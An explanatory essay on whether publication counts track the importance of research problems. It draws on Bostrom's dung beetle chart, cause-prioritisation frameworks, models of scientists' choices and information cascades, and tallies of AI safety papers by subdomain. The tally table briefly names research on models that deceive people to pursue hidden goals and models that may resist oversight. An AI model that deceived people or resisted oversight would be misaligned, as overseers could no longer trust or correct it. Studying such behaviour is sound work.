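# Whether publication volume reflects the importance of problems in AI safety and philosophy

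## What a count of papers measures and what importance means

Publication volume is the number of papers on a problem in a stated set of venues over a stated period. Researchers and funders use it as evidence about which problems deserve work. Some take a large literature as a sign that a problem matters, because many trained people chose to spend their time on it, while others take a small literature as a sign that researchers have overlooked a problem. Both habits are common in AI safety (research on preventing harm from AI systems) and in philosophy, where importance is often hard to measure directly.

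The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the second conclusion in 2013, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom charted how many papers Scopus, a commercial database of academic literature, listed in August 2012 under "dung beetle", "snowboarding", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction". Human extinction had the fewest, and Bostrom called it striking that the subject received so little academic attention compared with less important topics.

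### How the count moves with the search

Kelsey Piper repeated a version of the comparison in Vox, quoting the researcher Anders Sandberg. In 2019 a writer on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, checked it in a post titled *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* On 4 February that year, the writer counted results dated 2018 or later on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, so each figure covers about thirteen months.

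| Query for human extinction | Results | Results for "dung beetle(s)" | Beetle results per extinction result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "human extinction" | 449 | 1,830 | 4.1 |
| adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" | 940 | 1,830 | 1.9 |
| adding asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and dangerous gamma-ray bursts | 1,180 | 1,830 | 1.6 |
| the same wide query, with "include citations" switched off | about 1,180 | 1,080 | 0.9 |

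In the last row, a change to one setting reverses the order. The writer withdrew that result after reading a sample of the papers. In the sample, the beetle papers were all about beetles, but many of the others had nothing to do with extinction, including physics papers that matched the gamma-ray terms. Two further attempts also counted irrelevant papers. Dropping "global" from "global catastrophic risk" almost closed the gap, but insurers use "catastrophic risk" for hurricanes and droughts. Adding "mass extinction" gave more than twice the beetle total, but nearly all of those papers were natural history.

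"Dung beetle" is an unusually precise search term because it refers to one group of animals and hardly anything else. No phrase picks out papers on human extinction as precisely, so a narrow query misses relevant papers and a broad one returns irrelevant ones. There were probably more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction over those thirteen months, but the size of the gap depends on the query.

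The result also depends on which topics are compared. A reader of *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction* wondered whether dung beetles are an unusually popular animal, and whether antelopes or sea urchins would give a less extreme chart. The same reader noted that existential risk is more or less an entire field, so it would be fairer to compare it with biology as a whole, which would make the gap look far worse.

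Two reviews from 2025 give larger and more careful counts. In *Spatial and temporal trends in dung beetle research*, Hemmings, Evans and Andrew assembled 4,145 peer-reviewed articles published between 1933 and January 2024. They searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science for "dung" together with "beetle", for the scientific names of beetle groups, and for words meaning "dung-eating" combined with words for beetles. They added 1,448 articles they had already collected, removed duplicates, and left out books and unpublished reports.

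For *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched the open database OpenAlex in July 2024 for documents with "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in the title, abstract or, where available, full text. A global catastrophic risk is usually defined as a risk of the death of a large fraction of humanity or of a comparable loss of well-being. The search returned 3,437 documents. The team grouped them by shared references, discarded documents with little or no connection to the rest, and read through the groups to remove those on other subjects, such as papers about the "existential risk" an illness poses to a patient. This left 1,105 documents.

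The beetle corpus is 1.2 times the size of the raw search results and 3.8 times the size of the filtered set. Neither ratio is very reliable. One corpus goes back to 1933, but Bostrom only introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. The beetle corpus contains only peer-reviewed articles, while the risk corpus isn't limited to them. A document could also appear in the risk search because it mentioned a phrase once, anywhere in its text.

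### The factors of a count

The number of papers that a search returns is roughly a product of four quantities:

papers counted = people working on the problem × papers each person writes × share accepted for publication × share the database and query cover

Each author of a paper with several authors is counted as having written a fraction of it. The search also adds false hits to the count. Differences in output per person, acceptance rates and database coverage can together change the count a great deal. Suppose a hundred people work on each of two problems. On the first problem, each person writes three papers a year, journals accept 60% of them, and the database holds 90% of those published, which makes 162 papers. On the second, each person writes one paper a year, journals accept 40%, and the database holds half of those published, which makes 20. The first count is about eight times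 the second, although the same number of people work on each problem.

Of the four factors, the number of people is closest to what most readers mean when they cite a count. It partly reflects how easy a field is to enter. The 2019 post noted that a college student can start on dung beetles with some bug traps and a trip to a national park, whereas few classes teach human extinction and few lists of open questions exist. The post also inferred that more people earn a living from the relevant biology and that papers on it are easier to publish. Both inferences are plausible, but the writer had no figures for staff or acceptance rates.

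Papers per person can badly distort the paper count in a small field. In two of the ten groups of papers that Jehn and colleagues identified, the founding texts and the work on food supply after a catastrophe, a few authors wrote most of the documents. If one of them changed jobs, the yearly count would drop even though the problem had not changed. The review also offers indirect evidence about acceptance. No single journal serves the whole field, so authors have to publish in venues meant for other subjects.

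Coverage is the factor with the best numbers. Web of Science returned 3,179 publications and Scopus 3,140, so neither database alone could have supplied more than about 77% of the corpus that Hemmings and colleagues ended up with. This is for a topic with distinctive vocabulary and settled scientific names. Where vocabulary varies, the loss can be much larger. Nuclear war, a textbook example of a global catastrophe, does not form a group of its own in the risk corpus. The first author's summary of the review, also called *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), suggests a reason: researchers on nuclear security were at work before the newer terms existed and may not use them. Bostrom conceded a related point in a footnote to the 2013 paper, which acknowledges a great deal of academic writing on individual existential risks. The chart counted none of it unless it used the words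 "human extinction". (Studies that count AI safety papers disagree with one another partly for this reason.)

A count also leaves out work that never becomes a paper. The 2019 post supposed that governments and other bodies outside science probably spend far more time and money on human extinction than on dung beetles.

An extrinsic factor is anything that changes the number of papers on a problem without changing the problem's importance. A grant programme can raise the number of people working on the problem, an editor's taste can raise or lower the share of papers accepted, and fashion can do both.

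### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The importance of a problem is how much good solving it would do or, if the problem is theoretical, how much understanding it would add. Tractability is how much progress a given amount of extra work would bring. Neglectedness is how little work a problem receives relative to what it merits.

The three terms come from debates about how to choose between causes. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives them a quantitative form in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, where importance goes by the name of "scale" and tractability by "solvability". The aim is to estimate the good that one more person, or one more dollar, would do. *Against neglectedness*, an essay whose author thinks the framework gives its last term too much weight, sets the formula out as three fractions:

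- scale: the good that comes from each percentage point of the problem that is solved
- solvability: how many percentage points get solved for every 1% rise in the resources devoted to the problem
- neglectedness: the percentage by which one more person, or one more dollar, raises those resources

Multiplying the three fractions cancels the inner terms and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. A count of papers is a rough proxy for the resources a problem already has, so on its own it helps estimate only the third fraction, not scale or solvability.

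Even as a measure of the resources devoted to a problem, a count of papers is incomplete, because it can miss indirect effort. 80,000 Hours distinguishes direct effort on a problem from indirect effort, which helps to solve the problem while aiming at something else. In its example, few institutes study the causes of ageing directly, but much of biomedical research contributes answers and methods, and most of the progress has probably come from that research. A search for papers on the causes of ageing would miss most of this work.

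The framework favours neglected problems because people usually take the best opportunities first, so returns diminish and a newcomer can achieve more where few others have worked. But neglect is a useful sign only when others are ignoring the problem for bad reasons, such as not valuing the people it affects. Ageing accounts for almost two thirds of global ill health by 80,000 Hours' estimate, but few people work on it, partly because many scientists believe it is very hard to solve. If they are right, the small literature is partly a sensible response to low tractability.

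The importance of a practical problem can sometimes be measured. According to the figures 80,000 Hours uses, cancer causes 8% of the world's ill health and malaria 2.7%, so on that measure ending cancer would do about three times as much good as ending malaria. Theoretical questions rarely allow such a calculation. The closest the framework comes is a remark that nobody can say how many people a breakthrough in physics will eventually affect, but that it would be a mistake to conclude that such breakthroughs do not matter.

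A theoretical question can be important in at least two senses. The first is that other conclusions depend on the answer. Bostrom held that assessing existential risk depends on unresolved problems in population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes containing different numbers of people, and in the theory of observation selection, which asks how to reason when evidence reaches us only because we exist to see it. On that view, both subjects matter partly because the practical question does. The second is that the answer is worth having for itself, because it would explain a great deal or show that many separate puzzles are really one. A question can be important in only one of these senses. For example, the answer to a question in metaphysics may reorganise a whole subject without changing anyone's decisions. Informed people can often say that one question is deeper than another, but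 neither sense of importance has an agreed unit, so "three times as deep" has no clear meaning.

### Three claims about counts

People who say that publication volume reflects importance may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The strictest version of the claim is that paper counts are proportional to importance, so that a problem twice as important has twice as many papers. This is almost certainly false if importance varies as widely as 80,000 Hours supposes. Its scoring table equates ending the risk of both nuclear war and pandemics with a 10% cut in the risk of extinction, and finding every dangerous asteroid with a cut of 0.00001%. Proportionality would then require a million papers on nuclear war and pandemics for each paper on finding asteroids. The organisation calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain, but even if the table overstates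 the ratio by a factor of a thousand, proportionality would still require a thousand papers for each one on asteroids.

Even a perfectly rational research community would not produce paper counts proportional to importance. Suppose it moved people between problems until one more person would do the same amount of good on any of them. By the formula above, if solvability stays constant as a field grows, each problem would end up with resources in proportion to its scale multiplied by its solvability, so a vast but hopeless problem would rightly have few papers.

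A weaker claim is that counts put problems in the right order even if they get the sizes of the differences wrong. The usual test is rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree. The asteroid example is compatible with this claim, because a thousand papers against a hundred is still the right order. The claim also makes sense for theoretical questions, where people can rank importance but not measure it. Bostrom's chart challenges the claim, but only in a very limited way, because it uses four hand-picked phrases, three of them presumably chosen for their contrast with the fourth.

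The remaining claim is that a growing count of papers on a problem shows that the problem is becoming more important. According to Jehn and colleagues, work on global catastrophic risk grew from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. It is very unlikely that the problem became fifteen times as important in those thirteen years. Over roughly the same period, several research institutes on the subject opened, and popular books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) brought it to a wider public. Some of the growth may be due to these developments and some to real changes in the risks, but the yearly totals don't show how much is due to each.

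The same series dips in 2020, although scientific output as a whole did not. Papers on pandemics increased that year, while every other group in the corpus shrank or stayed the same size. The reviewers attribute this to researchers turning to COVID-19. That was a reasonable response to an emergency, but it lowered the count for other catastrophes without making them less dangerous.

A field may also grow while its most important problems gain little. Bostrom warned that new money for existential risk would go disproportionately to relatively minor risks that established disciplines could study with familiar methods.

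### Why a count needs an outside measure of importance

Suppose a database lists 1,000 papers on one problem and 100 on another. Someone who assumes that researchers choose their problems well will conclude that the first matters more, while someone who already believes the two matter equally will conclude that the second is neglected. They agree on the counts but disagree about importance, which the counts do not measure.

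Judging whether a problem is neglected or gets the attention it merits requires a measure of importance other than the number of papers about it. This could be years of healthy life lost, a reasoned estimate of the lives at stake, or the judgement of people who know the problems but did not form that judgement by looking at how much others publish. If the number of papers defined importance, no problem could be neglected, because each would by definition get exactly the attention it merits. And if a low number were enough to show neglect, even topics that deserve their obscurity would count as neglected.

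Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* responded to Bostrom's chart by calling the complaint about beetles and snowboarding "amusingly wrong-headed" and defending both as legitimate subjects. The magazine objected to the ranking of importance that Bostrom applied to the numbers, but did not dispute the numbers themselves. Beetle researchers can object on more practical grounds. Livestock graze about 26% of the planet's ice-free land, and Hemmings and colleagues describe how dung beetles return nutrients to the soil of those pastures and alter greenhouse gas emissions from dung.

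Bostrom also argued for the importance of existential risk independently of paper counts, based on the enormous number of future lives that an existential catastrophe would prevent. Anyone who accepts that argument has good reason to rank human extinction above dung beetles in importance. Concluding that extinction is neglected also requires assuming that more research would make progress. Bostrom makes this harder to assume when he says that the biggest existential risks do not suit ready-made scientific methods. The short bar on the chart could reflect researchers' indifference, the difficulty of the problem, or the choice of search phrase.

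## Models of how researchers choose problems

The best argument for treating paper counts as evidence of importance is that they pool many people's judgement. Suppose 101 researchers each choose between two problems, and each has a 60% chance of picking the more important one. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. This is the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. A large literature could then be strong evidence of importance even if each author had only a vague sense of what matters.

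Independence here means that one researcher's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Academics share teachers, conferences and reading lists, so this condition is hard to meet. If eleven supervisors judge for themselves and each has an equally large group of students who follow their view, there are only eleven independent judgements, and the majority is right about 75% of the time. If everyone follows a single famous survey article, the figure falls back to 60%. Baddeley (2013), in *Herding, social influence and expert opinion*, points out that some agreement among experts is healthy, because a result that many studies confirm is more likely to be true. But under uncertainty experts also use rules of thumb, which can pull their beliefs towards what others already think.

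The argument also holds only if researchers' choices reflect their views about importance. A researcher may think one problem matters more and still work on another because it is easier to finish or because fewer people work on it.

### How competition for credit spreads researchers out

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess and build models, and everyone agrees that crystallography is more promising. If each chemist picks the more promising method, they all use crystallography, and the community fails if only model-building would have worked.

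Kitcher then imagines chemists who care only about winning a prize for the discovery. If a method succeeds, everyone using it is equally likely to get the prize. A chemist's chance of winning is therefore the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. As more chemists use the better method, each one's chance of winning shrinks, until some do better by switching to the other method. Chemists stop switching when none of them can improve their chances by doing so.

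Suppose that a method with n people working on it succeeds with probability P(1 − exp(−n/k)). P is the highest chance of success the method could ever have, and k sets how many people it takes to get close to that. Kitcher assumes, for simplicity, that the two methods cannot both work. If there are N chemists and k is the same for both methods, the best number to put on the first method is

N/2 + (k/2) · ln(P₁/P₂)

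while prize-seekers settle near N · P₁/(P₁ + P₂). With 100 chemists, k = 10, and P equal to 0.6 for one method and 0.3 for the other, the best split is about 53 to 47. Prize-seekers end up at roughly 67 to 33. The chance of finding the structure is about 89% either way, compared with 60% if everyone uses the better method.

The result is worse if a method needs a critical mass of people before it makes much progress. A chemist who abandons the popular method on their own then gains nothing, so everyone in a large community can get stuck using it. Kitcher proposes that whole laboratories switch together. By the same reasoning, an important problem could have almost no papers because nobody wants to be the first to work on it.

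Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, makes a related case for the priority rule, the custom of crediting a discovery to whoever makes it first. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, describe how Strevens compared this rule with Marge, a scheme that rewards each scientist for how much they add to their project's chance of success. The priority rule draws more people to the project with the highest potential than Marge does, and in Strevens's analysis this comes closer to the best allocation of scientists.

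These models give only limited support to the idea that publication counts reflect importance. Both methods in Kitcher's model would answer the same question, so success is worth the same with either, and how scientists divide between them depends only on how likely each method is to work. Kitcher leaves the division of scientists between fields as a further problem and notes that the difficulty of retraining may hinder it.

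### The best division between two problems

The same approach extends to problems of unequal importance. Let V be the good that solving a problem would do, and let p(n) = 1 − exp(−n/k) be the chance that n researchers solve it. The expected good is V·p(n), and one more researcher adds about V·p′(n), where p′ is the slope of p. As in the perfectly rational community described earlier, if the best division between two problems puts researchers on both, an extra researcher would do the same good on either, so V·p′(n) is equal for the two.

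Take 100 researchers and two invented problems. Problem A has V = 10 and k = 5,000, while problem B has V = 1 and k = 20. A is ten times as important, but it would take 5,000 people to raise the chance of solving it to 63%, compared with 20 people for B. If n people work on A, the condition is

(10/5,000) · exp(−n/5,000) = (1/20) · exp(−(100 − n)/20)

Taking logarithms gives n ≈ 35.5, so 35 researchers work on A and 65 on B. The less important problem gets nearly twice as many researchers, even though nobody is biased or badly informed. Dividing researchers in proportion to importance, with 91 on A and 9 on B, would reduce the expected good from 1.03 to 0.54.

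So even a perfect allocation need not rank problems by importance. The ranking can also change with the size of the workforce:

| Researchers in total | Best number on A | Best number on B |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 | 64 |
| 100 | 35 | 65 |
| 130 | 65 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 932 | 68 |

The first 64 people have a 96% chance of solving B, so almost everyone who arrives later should work on A. A publication database would show A overtaking B, although neither problem's importance had changed.

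Counts reflect importance better when problems are equally tractable. If k is 20 for both problems, the best division of 100 researchers is 73 on A and 27 on B, so the more important problem gets more people. But the gap is k · ln(V_A/V_B), or 46 people, however large the workforce grows. With 1,000 researchers, the split would be 523 to 477, so a problem ten times as important would get only about 10% more researchers.

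Researchers competing for credit would not reach the 35–65 split in the original example. Suppose that the prize for each problem is proportional to its importance and that the first person to solve it gets the whole prize. If researchers are equally able, each of the n people working on a problem can expect V·p(n)/n. This is about 0.002 on A and 0.0099 on B even with all 100 people there, so all 100 choose B. Nobody would move to A until B had about 500 people. The expected good falls only from 1.03 to 0.99, but A, the more important problem, gets no papers.

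Paying each person for what they add, as Marge does, would produce the 35–65 split. Under the winner-takes-all rule, the prize for A would have to be about 74 times the prize for B to attract 35 people. This fits a result by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren, summarised in *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012), that research communities may have to over-reward their key challenges to make sure somebody solves them. If they do, a problem's prestige is a poor guide to its importance.

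### Objections to the credit models

In *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016), Bergstrom, Foster and Song give scientists the option of staying out. Each scientist decides whether to leave everyday work and join a race to solve a major problem. Joining has a fixed cost, such as learning new techniques or equipping a laboratory, and time spent on the race is time lost to other work. If all scientists are equally able, the model implies that the number who join is about

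(prestige of solving the problem − difficulty × cost of time) ÷ cost of joining

Halving the resources needed to join a problem would double the number of people working on it. This supports the suspicion that some papers on dung beetles exist because the beetles are easy to start studying. The formula does not include the benefit to society. Bergstrom and colleagues treat it separately and allow that scientists may gain prestige from problems of little social value while academia undervalues important ones. In their model, too many or too few people may join a problem.

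Publishing partial results can make this worse. In one of the paper's examples, two microbiologists study how a bacterium spread from songbirds to poultry. Sequencing its genome takes few resources to start and earns most of the credit, so both do it. Working out the mechanism takes more resources and earns less credit. If the microbiologists can publish the sequencing separately, the one with fewer resources drops out afterwards, whereas both would stay to the end if they could publish only a complete solution. As a result, researchers can put too much effort into the rewarding early stages of a problem and too little into the hard part.

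Muldoon and Weisberg argue that Kitcher and Strevens assume scientists know too much. In the credit models, every scientist knows how many people are working on each project and how likely the project is to succeed with any given number of people. Muldoon and Weisberg simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects with the same reward and the same maximum chance of success, one of them harder. Each scientist could see only the choices of colleagues within a certain distance, which represented the reach of communication. When that distance was 24 units, everyone could see everyone else and the results matched Strevens's. At 12 units or less, most scientists chose the easier project, and below 7 units nobody worked on the harder one.

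The simulated scientists also held different beliefs about how hard the projects were. In a community of 500, between 1% and 12% chose the wrong project as a result, always the easier one. In a community of 50, about 17% wrongly chose the harder project. The simulations therefore show that equally valuable projects can attract unequal numbers of scientists, but not that ignorance always favours easy problems.

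How serious this is depends on the size of the field. Muldoon and Weisberg accept that people in some very small subfields may know what everyone else is doing. In larger ones, researchers can look up published papers but often can't see what others have just started, so several groups may choose the same problem because it looked neglected.

Other objections concern the priority rule. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, argues that the case for the rule assumes findings will replicate, although the rule itself discourages replication. A problem may then have many papers reporting new results and few checking old ones. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, question whether the rule regulates research as its defenders suppose, given how news of discoveries spreads.

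Strevens later examined how the rule can fail, in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013). Herding here means that one research programme attracts far more people than it should. Weisberg's *Modeling herding behavior and its risks* (2013) traces herding to scientists' reluctance to take research risks. In its models, rewarding risky research has a small but significant effect on a community's progress.

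### Information cascades

In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed that cascades can form even when everyone reasons correctly and nobody cares about fitting in.

To apply their model to research, suppose that people decide one after another whether to work on a new problem. The problem is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, and working on it takes effort valued at 1/2. Each person has a private hint about the problem's value that is right with probability p > 1/2. People can see what everyone before them chose, but not the hints behind those choices.

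1. The first person follows their own hint, joining if it is good and staying out if it is bad.
2. The second person can infer the first person's hint. If the two hints agree, the second person makes the same choice. If they conflict, the evidence is balanced and the second person tosses a coin.
3. If the first two people joined, the third joins even with a bad hint. That bad hint cancels the first person's good one. The second person may have joined because of a coin toss, but is more likely to have had a good hint, so the evidence still favours joining. At p = 0.6, the chance that the problem is worthwhile is then 53%.
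4. The fourth person knows that the third would have joined regardless, and so learns nothing from that choice. The fourth is in the same position as the third and joins too, as does everyone afterwards.

If the first two people stay out, everyone else stays out for the same reason. If one joins and the other doesn't, their choices cancel out and the third person decides as if they were first.

After two people, the chance of a wrong cascade is (1 − p)(2 − p)/2, and the chance that no cascade has started is p(1 − p). Because the process starts again whenever there is no cascade, the chance of eventually ending up in a wrong one is

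(1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

At p = 0.6, the chance of a wrong cascade is about 37%. A person who relied on a single hint would be wrong 40% of the time, so the whole community does hardly better than one of its members. A majority of 101 independent people with hints of the same quality would be wrong only about 2% of the time. With better hints, the chance of a wrong cascade falls to 19% at p = 0.75 and 6% at p = 0.9. Cascades also start quickly. The chance that none has begun after ten people is less than 0.1%.

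A cascade is easy to break because, however many people join it, their choices reflect only the hints of the few who chose before it began. One piece of public evidence, even if it is slightly weaker than one person's private hint, can make people consider their own hints again. In the paper's calculations for p = 0.75, the chance of being in the right cascade by the thousandth person rises from 81% with no public evidence to 98% when an average of ten pieces are released along the way. Someone with much better private information can also break a cascade by choosing differently.

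People can reverse their behaviour merely because they suspect that circumstances have changed. In one example, the chance that the right choice changes after the hundredth person has chosen is 5%, but the chance that people's behaviour reverses is more than 9%. A topic could therefore go out of fashion without becoming any less important.

### How well cascades describe research

The model only partly fits academic research. Researchers publish their data and arguments, whereas people in the model see only one another's choices. If the hints were public too, enough contrary evidence would change people's minds. However, researchers usually give evidence for their findings and explain much less about how they weighed the topic against others. A newcomer may learn a lot about a problem without learning whether the people working on it think it is the most important one.

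The model also leaves out how researchers affect one another's rewards. A crowded topic deters newcomers because each person has less chance of being first, but it also attracts them with reviewers, jobs and citations, and grant programmes can add to the attraction. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that when people gain from making the same choice, or are penalised for making a different one, conformity becomes harder to break as more people join. Such incentives could keep researchers on an overcrowded topic despite evidence that would end a pure cascade.

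Two other differences make wrong cascades less likely in research. People in the basic model must either join or stay out, but a researcher can spend a month on a topic before committing to it. With a continuous range of choices, behaviour generally converges on the right one. The basic model also assumes that a problem is worth the same to everyone. Researchers have different skills and interests, so they learn less from one another's choices, and cascades start later or not at all.

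There is little direct evidence that cascades shape research topics. The 1992 paper's best cases come from medicine, where surgeons removed millions of children's tonsils without controlled studies to support the practice. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, the operation was six times as common in New England as in Sweden. For science, the paper argues more loosely that few physicists can check the evidence for every major theory, so a theory's acceptance can be expected to depend on the reputation of its early supporters. This is plausible, but it concerns which theories people accept rather than which problems they work on. Topics in philosophy gain and lose popularity over decades, which is consistent with both cascades and real changes in what is worth studying.

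People who use paper counts to choose a topic may be taking part in a cascade themselves. In the model, a newcomer needs to know only the number of people who joined minus the number who stayed out. A paper count roughly measures the first number but not the second. Fifty papers could come from a problem that sixty people considered or from one that five thousand considered and mostly turned down.

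## How many papers AI safety topics receive

The most detailed count of AI safety papers by topic is a tracker released in 2026. It covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. Machine-learning researchers publish most of their main results at conferences rather than in journals. The three conferences accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026, which hadn't yet taken place.

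The team used a language model to sort the papers, based on their titles and abstracts, into four classes: AI safety (work on misaligned or highly capable systems); truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and everything else. The model then put each safety paper in one of 17 subdomains and scored how central safety was to the paper. The team separately searched the full texts to record the organisations and funders behind the safety papers.

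In 2019, 9 of the 2,701 papers accepted at the conferences were about safety (0.3%). There were 101 safety papers in 2023 (1.5%), 370 in 2024 (4.2%), 744 in 2025 (6.1%) and 999 in 2026 (8.3%). The total from 2019 to 2026 was 2,328. Over those seven years, the annual number of safety papers grew 111-fold while the number of all accepted papers more than quadrupled, so safety's share rose 25-fold. The conferences' overall acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30%, but the tracker has no separate rate for safety papers.

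The share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and chat models gave researchers new systems to attack, train and inspect. Their spread probably made safety more urgent, but it also made safety experiments easier to run.

### Counts by topic

| Subdomain | What researchers study | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | how a model arrives at its outputs, often from its internal workings | 657 |
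| Alignment training | how to train models to act as people intend | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | how to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them | 298 |
| Red-teaming | how models misbehave under deliberate attack | 286 |
| Safeguards | filters and other defences around a model in use | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | how to supervise models on tasks that people struggle to check | 164 |
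| Dangerous-capability evaluations | whether models can do harmful things, such as carry out cyberattacks | 55 |
| Monitoring | how to spot signs of trouble in a model's behaviour or reasoning | 53 |
| Multi-agent safety | risks from AI systems interacting with one another | 45 |
| Scheming and deception | whether models mislead people, especially to pursue hidden goals | 34 |
| Agent foundations | the mathematics and philosophy of goal-directed agents | 27 |
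| Policy and governance | laws, standards and institutions | 26 |
| Control | how to get useful work safely from models that may resist oversight | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | where AI is heading and how to prepare | 8 |
| Model organisms | models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them | 5 |
| Biorisk | whether AI could help people cause biological harm | 3 |
| AI welfare | whether AI systems have interests that matter morally | 2 |

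The four largest subdomains account for 73% of the papers and the five smallest for 1.2%. Interpretability has 73 papers for each paper on control.

A late start explains little of the gap. Some of the small topics are young, such as control, which became a named research programme only at the end of 2023, but 91% of the safety papers in the tracker date from 2024 or later. The one-subdomain rule may explain some of the gap. A paper on detecting lies from a model's internals could reasonably count as interpretability, monitoring or deception, but it adds to only one of the three totals.

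### Three estimates for 2025

Two other studies estimate how much of the research published in 2025 was about safety. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) uses language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searches titles and abstracts for keywords. It argues that AI developers and researchers overlook addiction and the loss of skills.

| Estimate | Venues | Topic classification | Safety papers in 2025 |
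|---|---|---|---|
| Conference tracker | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | a language model picks one of four classes | 744 of 12,249 (6.1%) |
| Silva | the same three, AAAI (a general AI conference), three language-processing conferences and three ethics conferences | a language model picks one of four classes, then a second removes papers in which safety is a side issue | 1,282 of 20,160 (6.4%) |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the main language-processing conferences | keywords for safety in general and for areas such as toxicity, fairness and factual accuracy | over 2,000 of about 18,000 (about 12%) |

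Topic classification is the rule, keyword list or model used to decide which papers are on a topic. The first two estimates are close, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because the studies overlap in sources and methods. About 61% of Silva's papers for 2025 come from the tracker's three conferences. Both studies use models from the DeepSeek family, their four classes are nearly the same, and all 17 of the tracker's subdomains are among Silva's 19. If the classification they share is wrong, both estimates are wrong in the same direction.

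Silva's own figure would be higher without the second step, which removed 990 of the 3,172 papers that the first had labelled as safety. Before this step, safety's share in 2025 was about 8%. Silva tested the labels by running a model from a different family on samples of the papers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two models scored 0.89 on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all, and 0.46 on whether the concern was central to it. The second score is low partly because most papers passed. The models gave the same answer on that question for 85% of the sampled papers.

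Chalkidis and Søgaard get a higher figure mainly because they count more subjects as safety. Their rule can include papers on biased language models or false statements by chatbots, whereas Silva usually classifies bias as ethics and false statements as reliability. Adding Silva's ethics papers to the safety papers at the machine-learning and language-processing conferences gives 10.6%, which closes most of the gap with Chalkidis and Søgaard's 12%. Keyword searches also catch papers that use a word in another sense. Chalkidis and Søgaard chose narrower terms to limit this, such as "child abuse" instead of "child", but they had too many papers to check by hand. They say the method is adequate for general trends but not for precise numbers.

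The trend also depends on the definition. Counted by keyword, safety's share of papers rose from about 9% in 2022 to 12% in 2025, an increase of a third. In the tracker, it rose sixfold over the same years, from 1.0% to 6.1%. Work on fairness, toxicity and factual accuracy was already common in 2022, so including it makes the later growth look much smaller.

The tracker and Silva differ less in how they rank topics than in their totals. Across the 17 subdomains they share, the rank correlation between their counts is about 0.91. Interpretability comes first in both, with 761 papers in Silva's count, while biorisk and AI welfare come last, with one paper each. Some topics in the middle have very different ranks. For example, dangerous-capability evaluations rank seventh in the tracker and twelfth in Silva, perhaps because Silva has a separate category for evaluations of harm and trustworthiness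 and leaves out 2026.

The two studies disagree more about the early years. In the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva's data, interpretability and related work already made up 56% of safety papers in 2020. The tracker has only 26 safety papers from 2020 and Silva's study has 34, so deciding a few borderline papers differently could change the order.

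Shares can also mislead when a field grows this fast. Silva describes agent foundations as having almost disappeared, although the number of papers on it rose slightly, from 6 in 2020 to about 8 in 2025. The share Silva reports fell from 17.6% of 34 safety papers to 0.6% of 1,282 because the rest of the field grew far faster.

### The boundary between safety and ethics

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) is mainly about the dividing line between the two subjects. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, not including the 2025 editions of ICML and NeurIPS. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard those that weren't really about either subject. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 contained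 only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

Safety and ethics researchers mostly co-author within their own group, which accounts for 83.1% of co-authorship links among authors with at least two papers in the set. Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers, and found that 1% of authors appear in 58% of them. They take this as a sign that contact between the fields depends on a few people. It does, but mostly because a few authors have very many collaborators, which has little to do with safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the same 1% still appeared in 53% of the chains. The split is also less sharp among individuals than among papers, since just over half of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both vocabularies.

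The division between ethics and safety researchers matters when counting papers because the two groups can use different words for similar problems. Roytburg and Miller note that ethics researchers write about "transparency" and safety researchers about "interpretability", though both are responding to models whose workings are hard to understand.

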